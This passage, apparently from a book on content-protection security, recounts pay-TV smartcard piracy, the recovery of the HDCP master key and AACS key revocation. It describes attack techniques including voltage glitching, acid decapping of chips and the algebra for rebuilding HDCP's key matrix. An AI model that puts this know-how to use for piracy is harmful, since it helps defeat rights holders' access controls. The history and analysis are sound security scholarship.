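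The 09 card had another defence against copying. The broadcast could include short coded commands, called nanocommands, that made the card jump into obscure parts of its machine code, and many of them changed the calculation. A clone with a different processor had to imitate all of this. Kuhn judged in the slides *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* that such tricks worked for only a few days. BSkyB was sending countermeasures against clones again in 1995, so pirates had presumably broken the 09 card within its 17 months of service.

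On 31 October 1995 BSkyB switched to the series 10 card, which had a second, custom-made chip beside the processor. A clone would have to reproduce that chip as well. In a workaround shown in Kuhn's slides, the pirate drilled two 1 mm holes in the card, filled them with conductive silver ink to reach the wiring, and cut one connection with a knife. An external DS5002, a security processor that Kuhn had broken, then replaced the card's own processor and used BSkyB's custom chip as it was.

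Kuhn (2000) reports in *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* that two commercial pirates, in Ireland and Germany, separately reconstructed the series 10 algorithm. BSkyB and News Datacom, by then renamed NDS, acted successfully against both, and the algorithm never became public. Specialists also broke the series 11 and 12 cards but decided to keep quiet about it. The European Union had already told its members to outlaw commercial cloning by May 2000. Kuhn thought that NDS had learned from constant attacks to make what were probably the most secure smartcard processors on the market. BSkyB stopped using VideoCrypt on 1 October 2001.

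Kuhn concludes in his slides that pirates will reverse engineer any security chip "within weeks" if they see a chance of a million dollars in profit. But he had written in 1996 that it took a long time to obtain the new function after each change of card. Reverse engineering the later cards seems to have been a slower process that only a few well-equipped people could carry out, and that they had good reason to hide.

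### DirecTV and the cards that pirates rewrote

DirecTV began broadcasting in the United States in 1994, also with cards from News Datacom. Its first card, the F card, was based on BSkyB's 09 card, which pirates in Europe had broken by 1995. The second, the H card, came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. In January 2001 The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* described four years of pirate use of the H card, which would put the break within months of its release. The next card, the HU, lasted longer, but hacked versions were appearing on the grey market by then, about two years after its introduction.

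Sullivan explains that pirates generally couldn't make new DirecTV cards, so they altered the software on genuine ones to unlock every channel. DirecTV had trouble detecting this because the satellite link runs only one way, and pirates unplugged the telephone line that receivers used to report back. H cards regularly sold on eBay for over $400, according to an account quoted in Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack*.

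DirecTV could also rewrite the cards through the satellite signal. It sent programs that looked for altered code and trapped any card that had it in an endless loop. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* describes how pirates responded with unloopers, devices that lowered the card's supply voltage to break the loop. Unloopers used a form of voltage glitching and were sold as repair tools years before the console modchips.

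The pirates then made their altered cards read-only. DirecTV sent a few new bytes to every card and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card that lacked them. The owner of an altered card had to add the bytes by hand or make the card writable again. According to Coding Horror, pirate programmers usually had new software ready 10 or 15 minutes after each update.

### Black Sunday

By November 2000 DirecTV had sent 63 of these updates, which together formed a program. Pirates who analysed it predicted that the company could use it to disable their cards permanently. They had installed it anyway because the receivers would not show a picture without it.

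On Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command that triggered the program. The program put an endless loop into the write-once part of the card's memory and changed the first eight bytes of each altered card to read "GAMEOVER".

Christopher Tarnovsky, a hacker NDS hired in the mid-1990s who later attacked a computer security chip, told *Wired* that he had created the countermeasure. He recalled sending it in about five dozen parts over two months. The Register gave a similar number, 63, but reported that the updates had begun more than a year earlier. Tarnovsky may have meant the last and fastest batches.

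Estimates of the damage vary widely. Coding Horror quotes the highest percentage, while Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* gives a lower one:

| Account | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Coding Horror | 100,000 cards, and 98% of pirates' ability to steal the signal | "Some estimate", in an account from the following days |
| Next TV | 75 to 80% of hacked cards | A pirate website in British Columbia |
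| Sullivan | 300,000 pirates | No stated origin |

If the countermeasure affected 100,000 cards and these were 98 per cent of the total, there were about 102,000 pirates. If it affected 300,000 and these were 75 to 80 per cent, there were 375,000 to 400,000. The lower percentage seems more credible, because The Register reported that the countermeasure did not affect pirates who used a PC to imitate a card. DirecTV gave no figure, though its spokesman called the countermeasure "by far our most successful effort".

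Within days, a pirate told Next TV that a programmer was testing a way round the damage. Dozens of websites soon advertised a "Black Sunday fix". The customer plugged an emulator board into the receiver in place of the card and connected it to a PC. He or she then put the damaged card in a separate reader, where the satellite signal could not reach it, and software on the PC made up for the parts that no longer worked. One pirate webmaster expected this arrangement to work until DirecTV stopped broadcasting for H cards. A source told Sullivan that most pirates were stealing signals again within months.

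### Laboratories described in court

Two broadcasters accused NDS of breaking their cards and giving the results to pirates. The first, the French group Canal+, made its own cards and sued in March 2002. It alleged that an NDS laboratory in Haifa had extracted the program from its card and that NDS had arranged for the code to appear on a pirate website. A file called Secarom.zip was posted there on 26 March 1999, and counterfeit cards then spread through Italy.

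The main witness was Oliver Kömmerling, who had written the 1999 smartcard paper with Kuhn. Leonard (2003), in *Satellite Espionage?*, reports that Kömmerling had set up the Haifa laboratory for NDS in 1996 and later fell out with the company. He swore that he had taught its staff there how to extract Canal+'s code. His account of what happened next was hearsay. He swore that NDS employees had told him that the code went to California and that Tarnovsky arranged its publication there. NDS and Tarnovsky's lawyer denied the allegations, and no court ruled on them, because Canal+'s owner agreed to drop the case when it sold its Italian satellite service to NDS's owner, News Corporation.

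EchoStar, which runs the Dish Network in the United States, made similar accusations in 2003, and its case went to trial in 2008. NDS engineers from Haifa testified that they had reverse engineered satellite-TV cards but denied leaking anything, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case*. NDS called reverse engineering standard practice in the electronics industry. Tarnovsky told the court he had built a device he called "the stinger", which could communicate with any smartcard, SC Magazine reported.

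The jury found that NDS had broken a federal communications law and a California law, but rejected the racketeering and Digital Millennium Copyright Act claims. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Amended Final Judgment* awarded EchoStar $1,500 in statutory damages but ordered it to pay nearly $18 million of NDS's legal fees. The court's *Permanent Injunction* identifies the violation as a test in November 2000, in which Tarnovsky received EchoStar's signal without permission. According to the injunction, both sides admitted to such testing and indicated that it was pervasive in the industry.

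The jury found some violations by NDS, but EchoStar failed to prove that NDS was behind its piracy problem. NDS's chairman overstated the verdict in Advanced Television's *Supreme Court win for NDS* (2012) by saying that the jury had "overwhelmingly exonerated" the company. Much of the evidence was weak. Next TV's *NDS, Dish Urged to Settle Up* reported that the judge was troubled by how much of it came from known pirates whom one side or the other now paid as consultants.

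The engineers' admission is much better evidence, since NDS had nothing to gain by inventing it and it agrees with what Kömmerling stated from first-hand knowledge. A company with a few specialists and its own laboratory could open competitors' cards as part of its ordinary business. The same staff also designed or tested NDS's own products, so the skills to protect a card and to break one were in the same building.

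### A security chip opened by one person

Chris Gerlinsky, a Canadian hacker, attacked DigiCipher 2, a system from the 1990s that had no removable card and had apparently stayed secure for more than 15 years. He described the system in *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?*, a 2016 talk at the Chaos Computer Club's hacker congress. According to the club's abstract for the talk, tens of millions of North American set-top boxes used DigiCipher 2. One chip in each box held all the keys and did all the unscrambling.

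The keys formed a chain. At the factory, the maker loaded seed keys unique to each box into battery-backed memory. The operator sent the same category key separately to each paying box, which decrypted it with its seed keys. The category key typically changed every month, though some operators kept one for years. The box used it to decrypt a program key for each channel, which changed daily. The chip then encrypted a counter with the program key to produce the working key, which unscrambled the picture. The working key changed every 133 milliseconds on some channels and every second on others.

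Gerlinsky started by dissolving the plastic package in nitric acid. He then stripped the chip's layers with a hardware-shop rust remover containing hydrofluoric acid, until the bits of its read-only memory appeared as black dots under a microscope. He wrote software to read the more than 260,000 bits from photographs. This gave him the program but not the secret keys, which were stored only in the battery-powered memory and disappeared when the power failed.

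He therefore needed control of a working chip. He sent it a short program disguised as an ordinary message, then briefly lowered its supply voltage, hoping it would jump to where the message was stored. The first success took some hours, and later ones took minutes or seconds. The designers had placed forbidden addresses in the middle of each key, so a loop that copied the memory in order would reset the chip before copying a complete key, but an attacker who could choose which addresses to read could avoid them.

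Gerlinsky could not glitch a chip inside a subscriber's box because it was connected to too many other parts. While the box was running, he lifted the chip's battery and ground pins with a tool made from a razor blade, attached another battery, and removed the chip with hot air. He extracted the keys from the first live chip he tried.

One obstacle remained, because the chip used a modified version of the DES cipher. Reverse engineering the circuit would have been slow, so Gerlinsky guessed that the designers had flipped a few bits of each 56-bit key before using it. There are only

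56 + 1,540 + 27,720 = 29,316

ways to flip one, two or three bits. His program found some of the answers in seconds and all 23 patterns in a couple of days. With them he could unscramble every channel from a provider, using the keys from a box that subscribed to only one.

The work took Gerlinsky about two years, with long breaks. He put two or three chips in the acid and erased the keys of three or four more while developing the glitch. Used boxes cost around $20 each. He had spent about $10,000 on his microscope equipment but thought a microscope costing $1,000 to $2,000 would have been good enough.

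Gerlinsky considered the design stronger than he had expected, and said the chip's age made it much easier to study. His attack shows what one experienced person could do in the 2010s to a 1990s chip that was still in use, but not how long the chip would have resisted a funded pirate laboratory when it was new. Older boxes had a slot for a replacement security card, but the operators never needed it, and the maker left it out of newer boxes.

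### Selling the output of a genuine card

Opening DigiCipher's chip was worthwhile partly because the working keys never left it. In a card-based system, the card must send the control word to the decoder, so an owner can read it from the contacts without attacking the chip. One paying subscriber can then pass the control words to others, who use them to unscramble the same channel. This is called control-word sharing or card sharing.

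Kuhn listed it in 1996 among the flaws that no new VideoCrypt card could remove. The decoder added nothing specific to itself or its card, so an answer from one card worked in every decoder tuned to that channel. The amount of data was tiny:

60 bits / 2.5 seconds = 24 bits per second

An hour of television needed 1,440 answers, or about 11.5 kilobytes at eight bytes each. Even a slow modem could send that in well under a minute.

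People shared these answers after the broadcast and also discussed ways to share them live. Someone with a genuine card logged its answers during an episode of *Star Trek* and put the file on a web page. Viewers without a card recorded the scrambled episode on video, then played it through a decoder while a PC supplied the answers. Kuhn designed the file format and wrote Season7, a program that could play the files. In his slides, he warns that a broadcaster might hide a mark in the answers to identify the subscriber, and suggests a program that compares logs by vote.

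Kuhn's slides list live sharing of control words as an old proposal that nobody had implemented, but the internet made it practical. Gerlinsky said in 2016 that people were sharing keys for some smartcard systems, and that systems following the international digital standard usually change keys every 5 to 30 seconds. Sharing 64-bit control words at that rate takes at most 13 bits per second. The card's resistance to acid, needles and glitches doesn't prevent this, because the card is working as its maker intended. A designer can encrypt each control word for one decoder, but then the decoder also holds a secret that needs protecting.

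VideoCrypt could also be broken without a card. Neighbouring lines of a picture are nearly identical, so a computer could try all 256 cut points for each line and keep the one that best matched the line above. In the mid-1990s a PC needed many seconds for each frame, and the recovered picture lost quality. Faster computers were bound to make the method easier.

### What renewability bought

NDS defended itself against Canal+ by saying that "all smart cards can be hacked if left in the field long enough", in a reply quoted by Out-Law News. The company therefore planned to replace its cards periodically and send countermeasures in between.

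Replacing the cards was expensive but affordable. In April 2002 DirecTV began mailing its fourth generation of cards, designed largely by its own engineers, and planned to send out more than 15 million over six months. An executive quoted in Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* said the change would cost "several tens of millions of dollars", with each card costing under $10. EchoStar replaced more than nine million cards in 2003 and put the cost to itself and its card supplier at $93 million, or about $10 a card. If a new card stays secure for two years, as the HU card roughly did, that is about 43 cents per card per month.

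By paying for a card swap, a broadcaster could choose the day the pirates' stock became worthless, as BSkyB did in 1994 and 1995. DirecTV could eventually turn off the signal that kept the repaired H cards working. But a swap did not end the pirates' trade. In 2011 a judge ordered Viewtech to pay EchoStar damages for selling more than a million boxes that could crack its signal, according to Satellite Today's *EchoStar Dish Network Win Two Key Court Decisions in Ongoing Lawsuits* (2011). The law set a minimum of $200 per box, so the damages came to over $200 million.

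Kuhn's slides propose a way to replace far fewer cards. The broadcaster creates 300 keys in ten rows of 30, and gives each card one key from every row. It then sends new session keys encrypted only under keys that the pirates lack. If pirates open 20 cards, the chance that they have any particular key is

1 − (29/30)²⁰ ≈ 0.49

A genuine subscriber needs a new card only if the pirates have all ten of the keys on the old one. The chance of that is

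0.49¹⁰ ≈ 0.0008

A broadcaster with ten million subscribers would have to replace about 8,000 cards. Film disc makers later used a related idea to revoke the keys of individual players.

The scheme works only if the broadcaster knows which keys the pirates have. Kuhn advised every operator to watch the pirate market continuously and analyse the devices on sale. This was possible because pirates had to advertise to make money, and the broadcaster could study any device they sold. An attacker who used the secret privately would sell nothing, so the broadcaster might never learn that it needed to replace the cards.

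## The HDCP master key, from published proof to published key

Kuhn's scheme for replacing pay-TV cards assumed that pirates would open only a limited number of them. HDCP, which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a screen, depended on the same assumption about its devices, and anyone with its specification could calculate that the limit was about forty. Cryptographers published the calculation in 2001, when it was still unclear whether television makers would adopt HDCP.

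A disc player removes the disc's encryption (AACS) and sends the film to the screen as uncompressed video. Without HDCP (High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection), the owner could attach a recorder to the cable and get a perfect copy. As Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains, HDCP is meant to encrypt the video and let each device check that the other has a licence. Intel developed HDCP, and an Intel subsidiary licenses it and issues the keys.

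### How two devices reach the same key

In HDCP's first version, each device has a public vector of forty digits, twenty ones and twenty zeros, and a private key of forty 56-bit numbers. When someone connects a player to a screen, the two devices exchange public vectors. Each device then adds up the twenty numbers in its own private key at the positions where the other's vector has a one, wrapping around at 2⁵⁶. Both devices get the same total, which an eavesdropper who saw only the public vectors can't calculate.

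The totals agree because the authority makes every private key from one secret 40 × 40 matrix, *M*. A player's public vector, *v*, selects twenty rows, and the player's private key is their sum, *vM*. A screen's public vector, *w*, selects twenty columns, and the screen's private key is their sum, *Mw*. Both devices calculate *vMw*, which is the sum of the 400 entries where the selected rows and columns cross.

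A smaller version uses a 3-by-3 matrix and vectors with two ones each. The matrix's rows are (3, 5, 2), (5, 1, 4) and (2, 4, 6). Its columns are the same as its rows, so players and screens can use the same rule.

| Device | Public vector | Rows added | Private key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 | 1 and 2 | 8, 6, 6 |
| B | 1 0 1 | 1 and 3 | 5, 9, 8 |
| C | 0 1 1 | 2 and 3 | 7, 5, 10 |

When A meets B, A adds its first and third numbers and gets 8 + 6 = 14. B adds its first and second numbers and gets 5 + 9 = 14.

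Suppose that someone extracts all three private keys. A's key plus B's contains row 1 twice and the other rows once each, so subtracting C's key leaves only row 1, doubled:

(8, 6, 6) + (5, 9, 8) − (7, 5, 10) = (6, 10, 4)

Row 1 is therefore (3, 5, 2). Subtracting it from A's key gives row 2, and subtracting it from B's gives row 3. The attacker now has the whole matrix and can do everything the authority can. No device contains the secret matrix, but every private key reveals part of it.

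### The limit of forty

In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that an attacker with forty independent pairs of public vectors and private keys can recover HDCP's secret master matrix in a few seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. The attacker can then decrypt the traffic between any two devices, impersonate either of them, or create valid keys for new ones.

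The last of these defeats revocation. If a device's private key leaked, the authority could put the device's public vector on a list, and players would refuse to send video to any device using that vector. (The licence also allowed revocation at the request of the US National Security Agency.) But a public vector can be any arrangement of twenty ones and twenty zeros, and there are about 138 billion of these, so a forger can always make a key that is not on the list.

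The devices' vectors must be independent because a vector that is a combination of the others adds no new equation. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used an example with this flaw in April 2006 when he explained the attack with four-number keys in Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*. A reader, Matt Mastracci, noticed that Felten's four conspirators could not work out a fifth device's key, because one of their equations followed from the other three. Felten fixed the example by changing one device. Mastracci also wrote a program, *HDCP Conspiracy Attack* (2006), that recovered a small matrix and could then generate any private key in milliseconds.

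Forty devices picked at random would probably not be enough. Crosby and colleagues generated 10,000 random sets of each size and counted how many contained forty suitable vectors:

| Devices in the set | Chance that they suffice |
|---|---|
| 40 | 29.5% |
| 42 | 77.3% |
| 44 | 94.0% |
| 46 | 98.2% |
| 48 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

An attacker doesn't have to open the spare devices, though, because devices give out their public vectors freely. The attacker can check a collection first and extract only the forty private keys needed. The authority also sold key pairs to manufacturers at $16,000 for 10,000, or $1.60 each, which makes forty worth $64.

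The specification did not describe how the authority made its keys, but Crosby and colleagues proved that no method could have been safe. Suppose device D's public vector equals A's plus B's minus C's. When D meets any other device, both must reach the same total. The other device's total with D equals its total with A plus its total with B minus its total with C, so D's private key must act like A's plus B's minus C's. The same is true of every combination, so the keys must behave as if they came from a matrix, however the authority makes them. Having the authority sign the public vectors would not have helped much, because it would have stopped people from inventing devices but not from eavesdropping on real ones or copying them.

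The number forty comes from a trade-off that Rolf Blom described in *An Optimal Class of Symmetric Key Generation Systems* (1985). His scheme gives each user of a network *k* secret numbers. Fewer than *k* users who pool their numbers learn nothing about anyone else's keys, but *k* users can work out all of them. Blom also stated that no scheme with this guarantee can use less storage. HDCP is closely related, with *k* set to 40, but it does not guarantee secrecy below that limit, since three devices can expose a fourth whose vector combines theirs.

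Raising the limit would have used more memory in every device. Each device's forty 56-bit numbers take up 280 bytes. To be safe against a single manufacturer with 10,000 keys, each device would have needed more than 10,000 numbers, or about 70 kilobytes. HDCP's designers wanted the whole system to fit in fewer than 10,000 logic gates. Crosby and colleagues estimated that standard cryptography would have taken fewer than 30,000 gates, and recommended abandoning HDCP.

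The industry went ahead anyway. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (2006), Felten found no sign that the paper had changed Hollywood's plans. One reader scolded him for explaining the flaw while manufacturers could still afford to fix it, instead of waiting until they had sold 100 million televisions. Another suggested that the industry hardly cared, because American law let it stop the sale of devices that defeat even weak encryption.

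### Forty-five graphics cards

On 13 September 2010, someone posted a 40-by-40 table of 56-bit numbers on Pastebin, a website for sharing text, with instructions for making keys. Intel tested it, and its spokesman Tom Waldrop said in TechRadar's *Intel*, "It does appear to be a master key." The post came ten and a half years after the first specification and nearly nine after the proof. Nobody outside the group responsible knew whether an insider had leaked the table or someone had calculated it.

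On 28 December 2024, segher and Wanda (2024) told the Chaos Computer Club's congress, in *The Master Key*, that they had calculated the HDCP master key. segher, a member of fail0verflow, had found the error that exposed the PlayStation 3's signing keys.

They first looked for key pairs in firmware updates that makers had published, and found seven, eight or nine. They considered getting the rest from Mac laptops but could not easily extract them. Wanda had been studying Nvidia's graphics chips for an open-source driver project. A low-end model stored its HDCP key in encrypted form on a separate memory chip, and a small processor inside the graphics chip decrypted it at start-up.

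That processor held 63 secret numbers, the same in every chip. Ordinary programs could not read them, but could copy them between protected registers and combine them with other numbers. The processor also ran Nvidia's own programs with full privileges if it received the right authentication code. Wanda isolated one bit of a secret, combined it with a valid code by exclusive-or, and submitted the result. The program still ran if the bit was 0, because the code was unchanged, and failed if the bit was 1. Reading all 63 secrets, at 128 bits each, took 8,064 attempts and did not require opening a chip. A second flaw let the hackers run their own code with full privileges and then copy the HDCP key from any card of that model. Nvidia had already corrected both flaws in its next design, so the attack worked on only a few models.

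Bushing, also of fail0verflow, bought about 45 cards from the retailer Newegg. When the group returned them, Newegg refunded them at that day's price, which gave the group a profit. If the cards' vectors were random, 45 of them had about a 96 per cent chance of being enough to recover the master key, according to the simulation above. The keys from the firmware updates could only have raised that chance.

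The equations had more than one solution. In the small example, recovering row 1 meant halving a number. In arithmetic that wraps around at 16, half of 6 can be 3 or 11, because 3 + 3 and 11 + 11 both equal 6. Either produces working keys. HDCP wraps around at 2⁵⁶ and has the same ambiguity. segher filled in the undetermined parts with random numbers, in case the published matrix revealed which cards the group had used. WikiLeaks declined to publish the matrix, so the group posted it on Pastebin.

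All this comes from the hackers themselves, fourteen years later, and they give no figure for their labour, which must have been the main expense. The method is credible, however, because another group recovered the master key from 41 monitors using ordinary equipment, without visibly damaging them.

### Little damage from a complete break

Felten had called HDCP a dead letter for security purposes but expected consumers to notice almost nothing. He considered it "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market". Waldrop also expected the system to continue, and said in Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* that Intel would use its legal options against unlicensed devices.

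Pirates also had other ways to get films. In Doom9's *HDCP Master key just cracked?* (2010), a discussion among video hobbyists, one contributor pointed out that a company could already build a decrypting box if it obtained licensed receiver chips. The authority could respond by revoking the keys in those chips. With the master key, the company would not need the chips or have to worry about revocation.

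Others soon showed that the key worked on live video. In 2011 Andrew Huang, who had tapped the original Xbox, presented bunnie studios' *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*. His device sat on the cable, read the public vectors and calculated both private keys to overlay its own picture on the encrypted one. The hardware went on sale to the public. The same year, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum attacked HDCP with a board built around inexpensive programmable chips. The Register's *Cheap-as-chips kit smashes Intel's HD video encryption* (2011) put the cost of their equipment at $200.

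### Version 2 and the boxes that get round it

The authority had published a replacement, HDCP 2, in 2008. It uses standard cryptography, including RSA and AES. Each receiver has its own RSA key pair and a certificate signed by the authority. The player chooses a random secret and encrypts it so that only the receiver can read it. Someone who opens forty screens gets forty unrelated keys and learns nothing about the authority's signing key.

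The designers still made a mistake in how they combined these parts. Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted*, a 2012 analysis of version 2.1 by the cryptographer Matthew Green, traces it to a feature that lets two devices skip the slow RSA step when they meet again. Some receivers have nowhere safe to store the shared secret *K*, so they encrypt it and give it to the player to keep. The encryption combines *K* by exclusive-or with a stream of bits *P*:

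*E* = *P* ⊕ *K*

*P* depends on a key inside the receiver and on a random number that the player supplies. An eavesdropper can record that number and *E*, then pose as a player, since the receiver never checks who is sending. The impostor supplies the same number again, so *P* is the same, and offers *E* as the new shared secret. The receiver encrypts it and returns

*P* ⊕ *E* = *P* ⊕ *P* ⊕ *K* = *K*

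With *K* the attacker can decrypt the recorded video. GliGli had used the same property of exclusive-or against the Xbox 360's bootloader.

Green also found that an attacker could defeat a test meant to keep the receiver within seven milliseconds of the player, which Alon Ziv of the company Discretix had discovered earlier. Martin Kaiser confirmed the first flaw on a Samsung television and a phone. The authority corrected both flaws in version 2.2, which makes *P* also depend on a random number from the receiver, but the new version protected only new devices.

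In November 2015 the Chinese company LegendSky released a box that could remove HDCP 2.2 from a video signal. Warner Bros and HDCP's licensing authority sued. LegendSky argued that the box converted the protection to an older version rather than stripping it, and the parties settled in May 2016. Converting a signal to version 1 leaves it with little protection, because anyone can now make version 1 keys. A screen must decrypt a film to show it, so any box that a player accepts as a screen can decrypt it too, without breaking RSA or AES.

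### What a proof shows that a product history cannot

In 2009, a table like Steil's would have listed HDCP as unbroken nine years after its specification, more than twice the longest time on his slide. Readers of the 2001 paper already knew that this long survival meant very little. The proof applied to every device that followed the specification, including those not yet built, whether or not anyone was trying to attack them. It also showed that better tamper resistance could make each key harder to extract but could not increase the number of keys an attacker needed. A product history cannot show any of this because it covers only attacks that people tried and disclosed.

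The proof showed what would follow if someone had forty keys, but not how soon anyone would get them. That depended on careless firmware updates, a flaw in one Nvidia processor and a few people's curiosity. Proofs that a system is secure are also conditional. Blom could guarantee that 39 conspirators would learn nothing under his scheme, but he could not mathematically rule out a fortieth person opening his device.

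## AACS disc keys and the race to revoke them

Revoking a stolen HDCP key became pointless once anyone could make new ones. AACS, which dates from 2005, has no such mathematical flaw. It encrypts films on Blu-ray discs and on HD DVDs, a rival format that soon lost to Blu-ray. The designers of AACS expected people to extract keys from players, so they gave the licensing authority, AACS LA, a way to stop a compromised player from decrypting any later disc.

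### From a player's keys to a film

A player leaves the factory without the key to any film. It has to work out each one from its own keys and from data on the disc. Van Schaik, Seto, Yurek and colleagues (2024), in *SGX.Fail*, reconstructed the steps for recent discs, which closely follow the public specification of the first version:

1. The player holds a set of secret device keys. It uses them to calculate a processing key.
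2. The disc's header contains several copies of a media key, each encrypted under a different processing key. The player decrypts the copy that matches its own.
3. The player combines the media key with an identifier that it reads from the disc. The result is the volume unique key. A PC's disc drive releases the identifier only to software that can prove it has a licence.
4. The volume unique key decrypts the title key, and the title key decrypts the film.

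An attacker can copy a key at any of these steps, but some keys are far more useful than others. A title key opens one film, whereas a player's device keys open every disc the player can play, as Princeton's CITP Blog (then called Freedom to Tinker) explained.

### Excluding one player out of eight

AACS LA could exclude a player by encrypting the media key separately for each of the others. With a billion players and 16 bytes for each copy, the header would take up 16 gigabytes. AACS instead uses a tree, a method that the cryptographers Naor, Naor and Lotspiech proposed in 2001. For eight players it looks like this:

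```
                  1–8
          1–4             5–8
      1–2     3–4     5–6     7–8
     1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8
```

The authority gives the top of the tree a secret value. A one-way function, which nobody can run backwards, turns the value at each point into values for the two points below it. Each player receives the values at the points that branch off its route from the top, but none on the route. Player 3's route runs through 1–4 and 3–4, so it receives the values at 5–8, 1–2 and 4.

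If player 3's keys leak, the authority encrypts the media key on new discs under a processing key made from the value at point 3.

| Player | Values it holds | How it reaches point 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–8, 3–4, 2 | From 3–4 |
| 2 | 5–8, 3–4, 1 | From 3–4 |
| 3 | 5–8, 1–2, 4 | It can't |
| 4 | 5–8, 1–2, 3 | It already has the value |
| 5 | 1–4, 7–8, 6 | From 1–4, through 3–4 |
| 6 | 1–4, 7–8, 5 | From 1–4, through 3–4 |
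| 7 | 1–4, 5–6, 8 | From 1–4, through 3–4 |
| 8 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | From 1–4, through 3–4 |

One entry in the header therefore serves seven players and excludes the eighth. If player 6's keys also leak, the authority uses two entries, one for players 1–4 except 3 and one for players 5–8 except 6. Each smaller group has its own set of values, so combining the keys from players 3 and 6 doesn't help an attacker, and AACS has no equivalent of HDCP's limit of forty. Excluding *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries, according to CCC conference slides by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

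The drawback is that each player has to store more keys. In the small tree, a player needs three values for the group of eight, two for its group of four and one for its pair, plus a key for discs that exclude nobody. Van Schaik and colleagues found 253 device keys in a real software player. That equals 22 + 21 + … + 1, which fits a tree with 2²² (about four million) places.

### From December 2006 to May 2007

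In December 2006 a hacker known as muslix64 released BackupHDDVD, a program that decrypted HD DVDs if the user supplied the title key. Edward Felten and Alex Halderman wrote on Freedom to Tinker that the program was not very important by itself but was the first step in a meltdown. Other people extracted title keys from PC player software and posted them online. In January, a reader of the blog counted keys for about 46 films.

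In February 2007, a member of the Doom9 video forum called arnezami extracted a processing key from a PC player. The authority could have used different processing keys on each disc, so that one key would open only some of them. But CITP Blog's *AACS* series reported that every disc so far seemed to list the same 512 processing keys, so arnezami's key opened every disc on the market. Because each player could calculate exactly one of the 512 keys, the leak also narrowed the source to about 0.2 per cent of players. Felten and Halderman could not explain why the authority had given up the protection of varying the keys. One reader suspected that the process for making discs was still too immature to use it.

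A player's device keys appeared online later that month. On 6 April AACS LA announced that it was expiring the keys of certain PC players (a copy of the notice at AVClub.gr has the reissue date, 16 April). InterVideo's WinDVD was one of those players. AACS LA could have blacklisted WinDVD's keys at once, but honest customers would then have been unable to play new discs, as CITP Blog's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007) pointed out. Before any blacklisting, InterVideo gave its customers a free update with new keys.

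The first discs to exclude the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May. A few customers got copies early and confirmed that the old keys no longer worked. On 17 May, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its AnyDVD program to copy the new discs too. According to CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again*, SlySoft had apparently extracted a key from a different player and kept it secret until the authority had blacklisted all the others. Within days, someone posted the new discs' processing key in a comment on the blog.

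The AACS licensing authority took about three months to revoke the leaked keys, and attackers could copy the new discs five days before they went on sale.

### How long each key stays usable

Felten and Halderman had argued since January that AACS would fail if attackers could find new keys faster than the authority could revoke old ones. Much of the delay in revoking keys came from contracts that entitled player makers to 90 days' notice before the authority blacklisted them. Pressing and shipping new discs would have taken several weeks anyway.

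Suppose that revocation takes 90 days and extracting a key takes 30. Attackers publish one key and start work on another player the same day. They have the next key by day 30 and keep it back until day 90, when the first stops working on new discs. No disc ever goes on sale protected. If extraction takes 150 days, discs released between day 90 and day 150 are safe at first. The protected share of each cycle is

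(150 − 90) / 150 = 40 per cent

If the authority cut its own delay to 30 days, the share would rise to 80 per cent. But the next key also opens the discs released during the gap, so those discs are protected only temporarily. The value of that temporary protection depends on how quickly a film earns its money.

CITP Blog took this into account in a model. Let *C* be the average time between breaks and *L* the time over which a disc earns most of the extra revenue that protection brings. The disc earns its remaining revenue at a rate of 1/*L*, while breaks arrive at a rate of 1/*C*. The studio's share is the earning rate divided by the two rates together:

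(1/*L*) / (1/*L* + 1/*C*) = *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If breaks come every 3 weeks (*C*) and a disc earns for 12 (*L*), the studio keeps 3/15, or 20 per cent. The blog's estimates, weeks for *C* and months for *L*, were guesses made without data. A reader objected that no film in the DVD top ten had been there for more than five weeks, and suggested an *L* of two or three weeks. With *L* at 3 weeks, the studio keeps half. The model also favours the authority by assuming that new discs can exclude a key as soon as attackers use it.

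Another reader noticed that the model assigns no value to a system that is already broken. Hackers had long ago broken the encryption on ordinary DVDs, yet the studios still used it. Copying may be too much trouble for most people, and the law keeps decryption tools out of ordinary shops. The model is therefore better at predicting whether discs can be copied than how much money studios lose. Its predictions about copying were good. Freedom to Tinker later reported that the studios had released four generations of discs, changing the keys every 90 days, and that popular tools could still decrypt all of them.

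As in Kuhn's scheme for pay-TV cards, the authority also had to know which keys had leaked. AACS allowed studios to vary short scenes so that a pirated copy would identify the player that had decrypted it, but the blog reported finding no disc that did this. If attackers sold a program containing the key, the authority could test the program instead. A reader suggested making a disc that only half the suspected players could open and checking whether the program could open it. Each test halves the number of suspected players, so 31 tests are enough for two billion players.

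### Why software players fell first

A software player has to put its keys in a PC's memory, where the owner can search for them with other programs. Every copy of a given version also used the same keys, so finding them in one copy exposed them for all. When AACS LA revoked WinDVD's keys in April 2007, nobody had found a problem with stand-alone players, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws* (2007).

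Someone attacking a stand-alone player had to buy it, open it and learn how its electronics and firmware worked. The keys they extracted were also less useful. Michael Ayers of AACS LA told PC World, in remarks quoted by CDRinfo, that each hardware player had its own keys, which the authority could revoke without affecting any other player. According to slides from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, hardware players also needed "key conversion data", which PC drives did not read from the disc, so keys from a broken hardware player would not work in a PC copying program.

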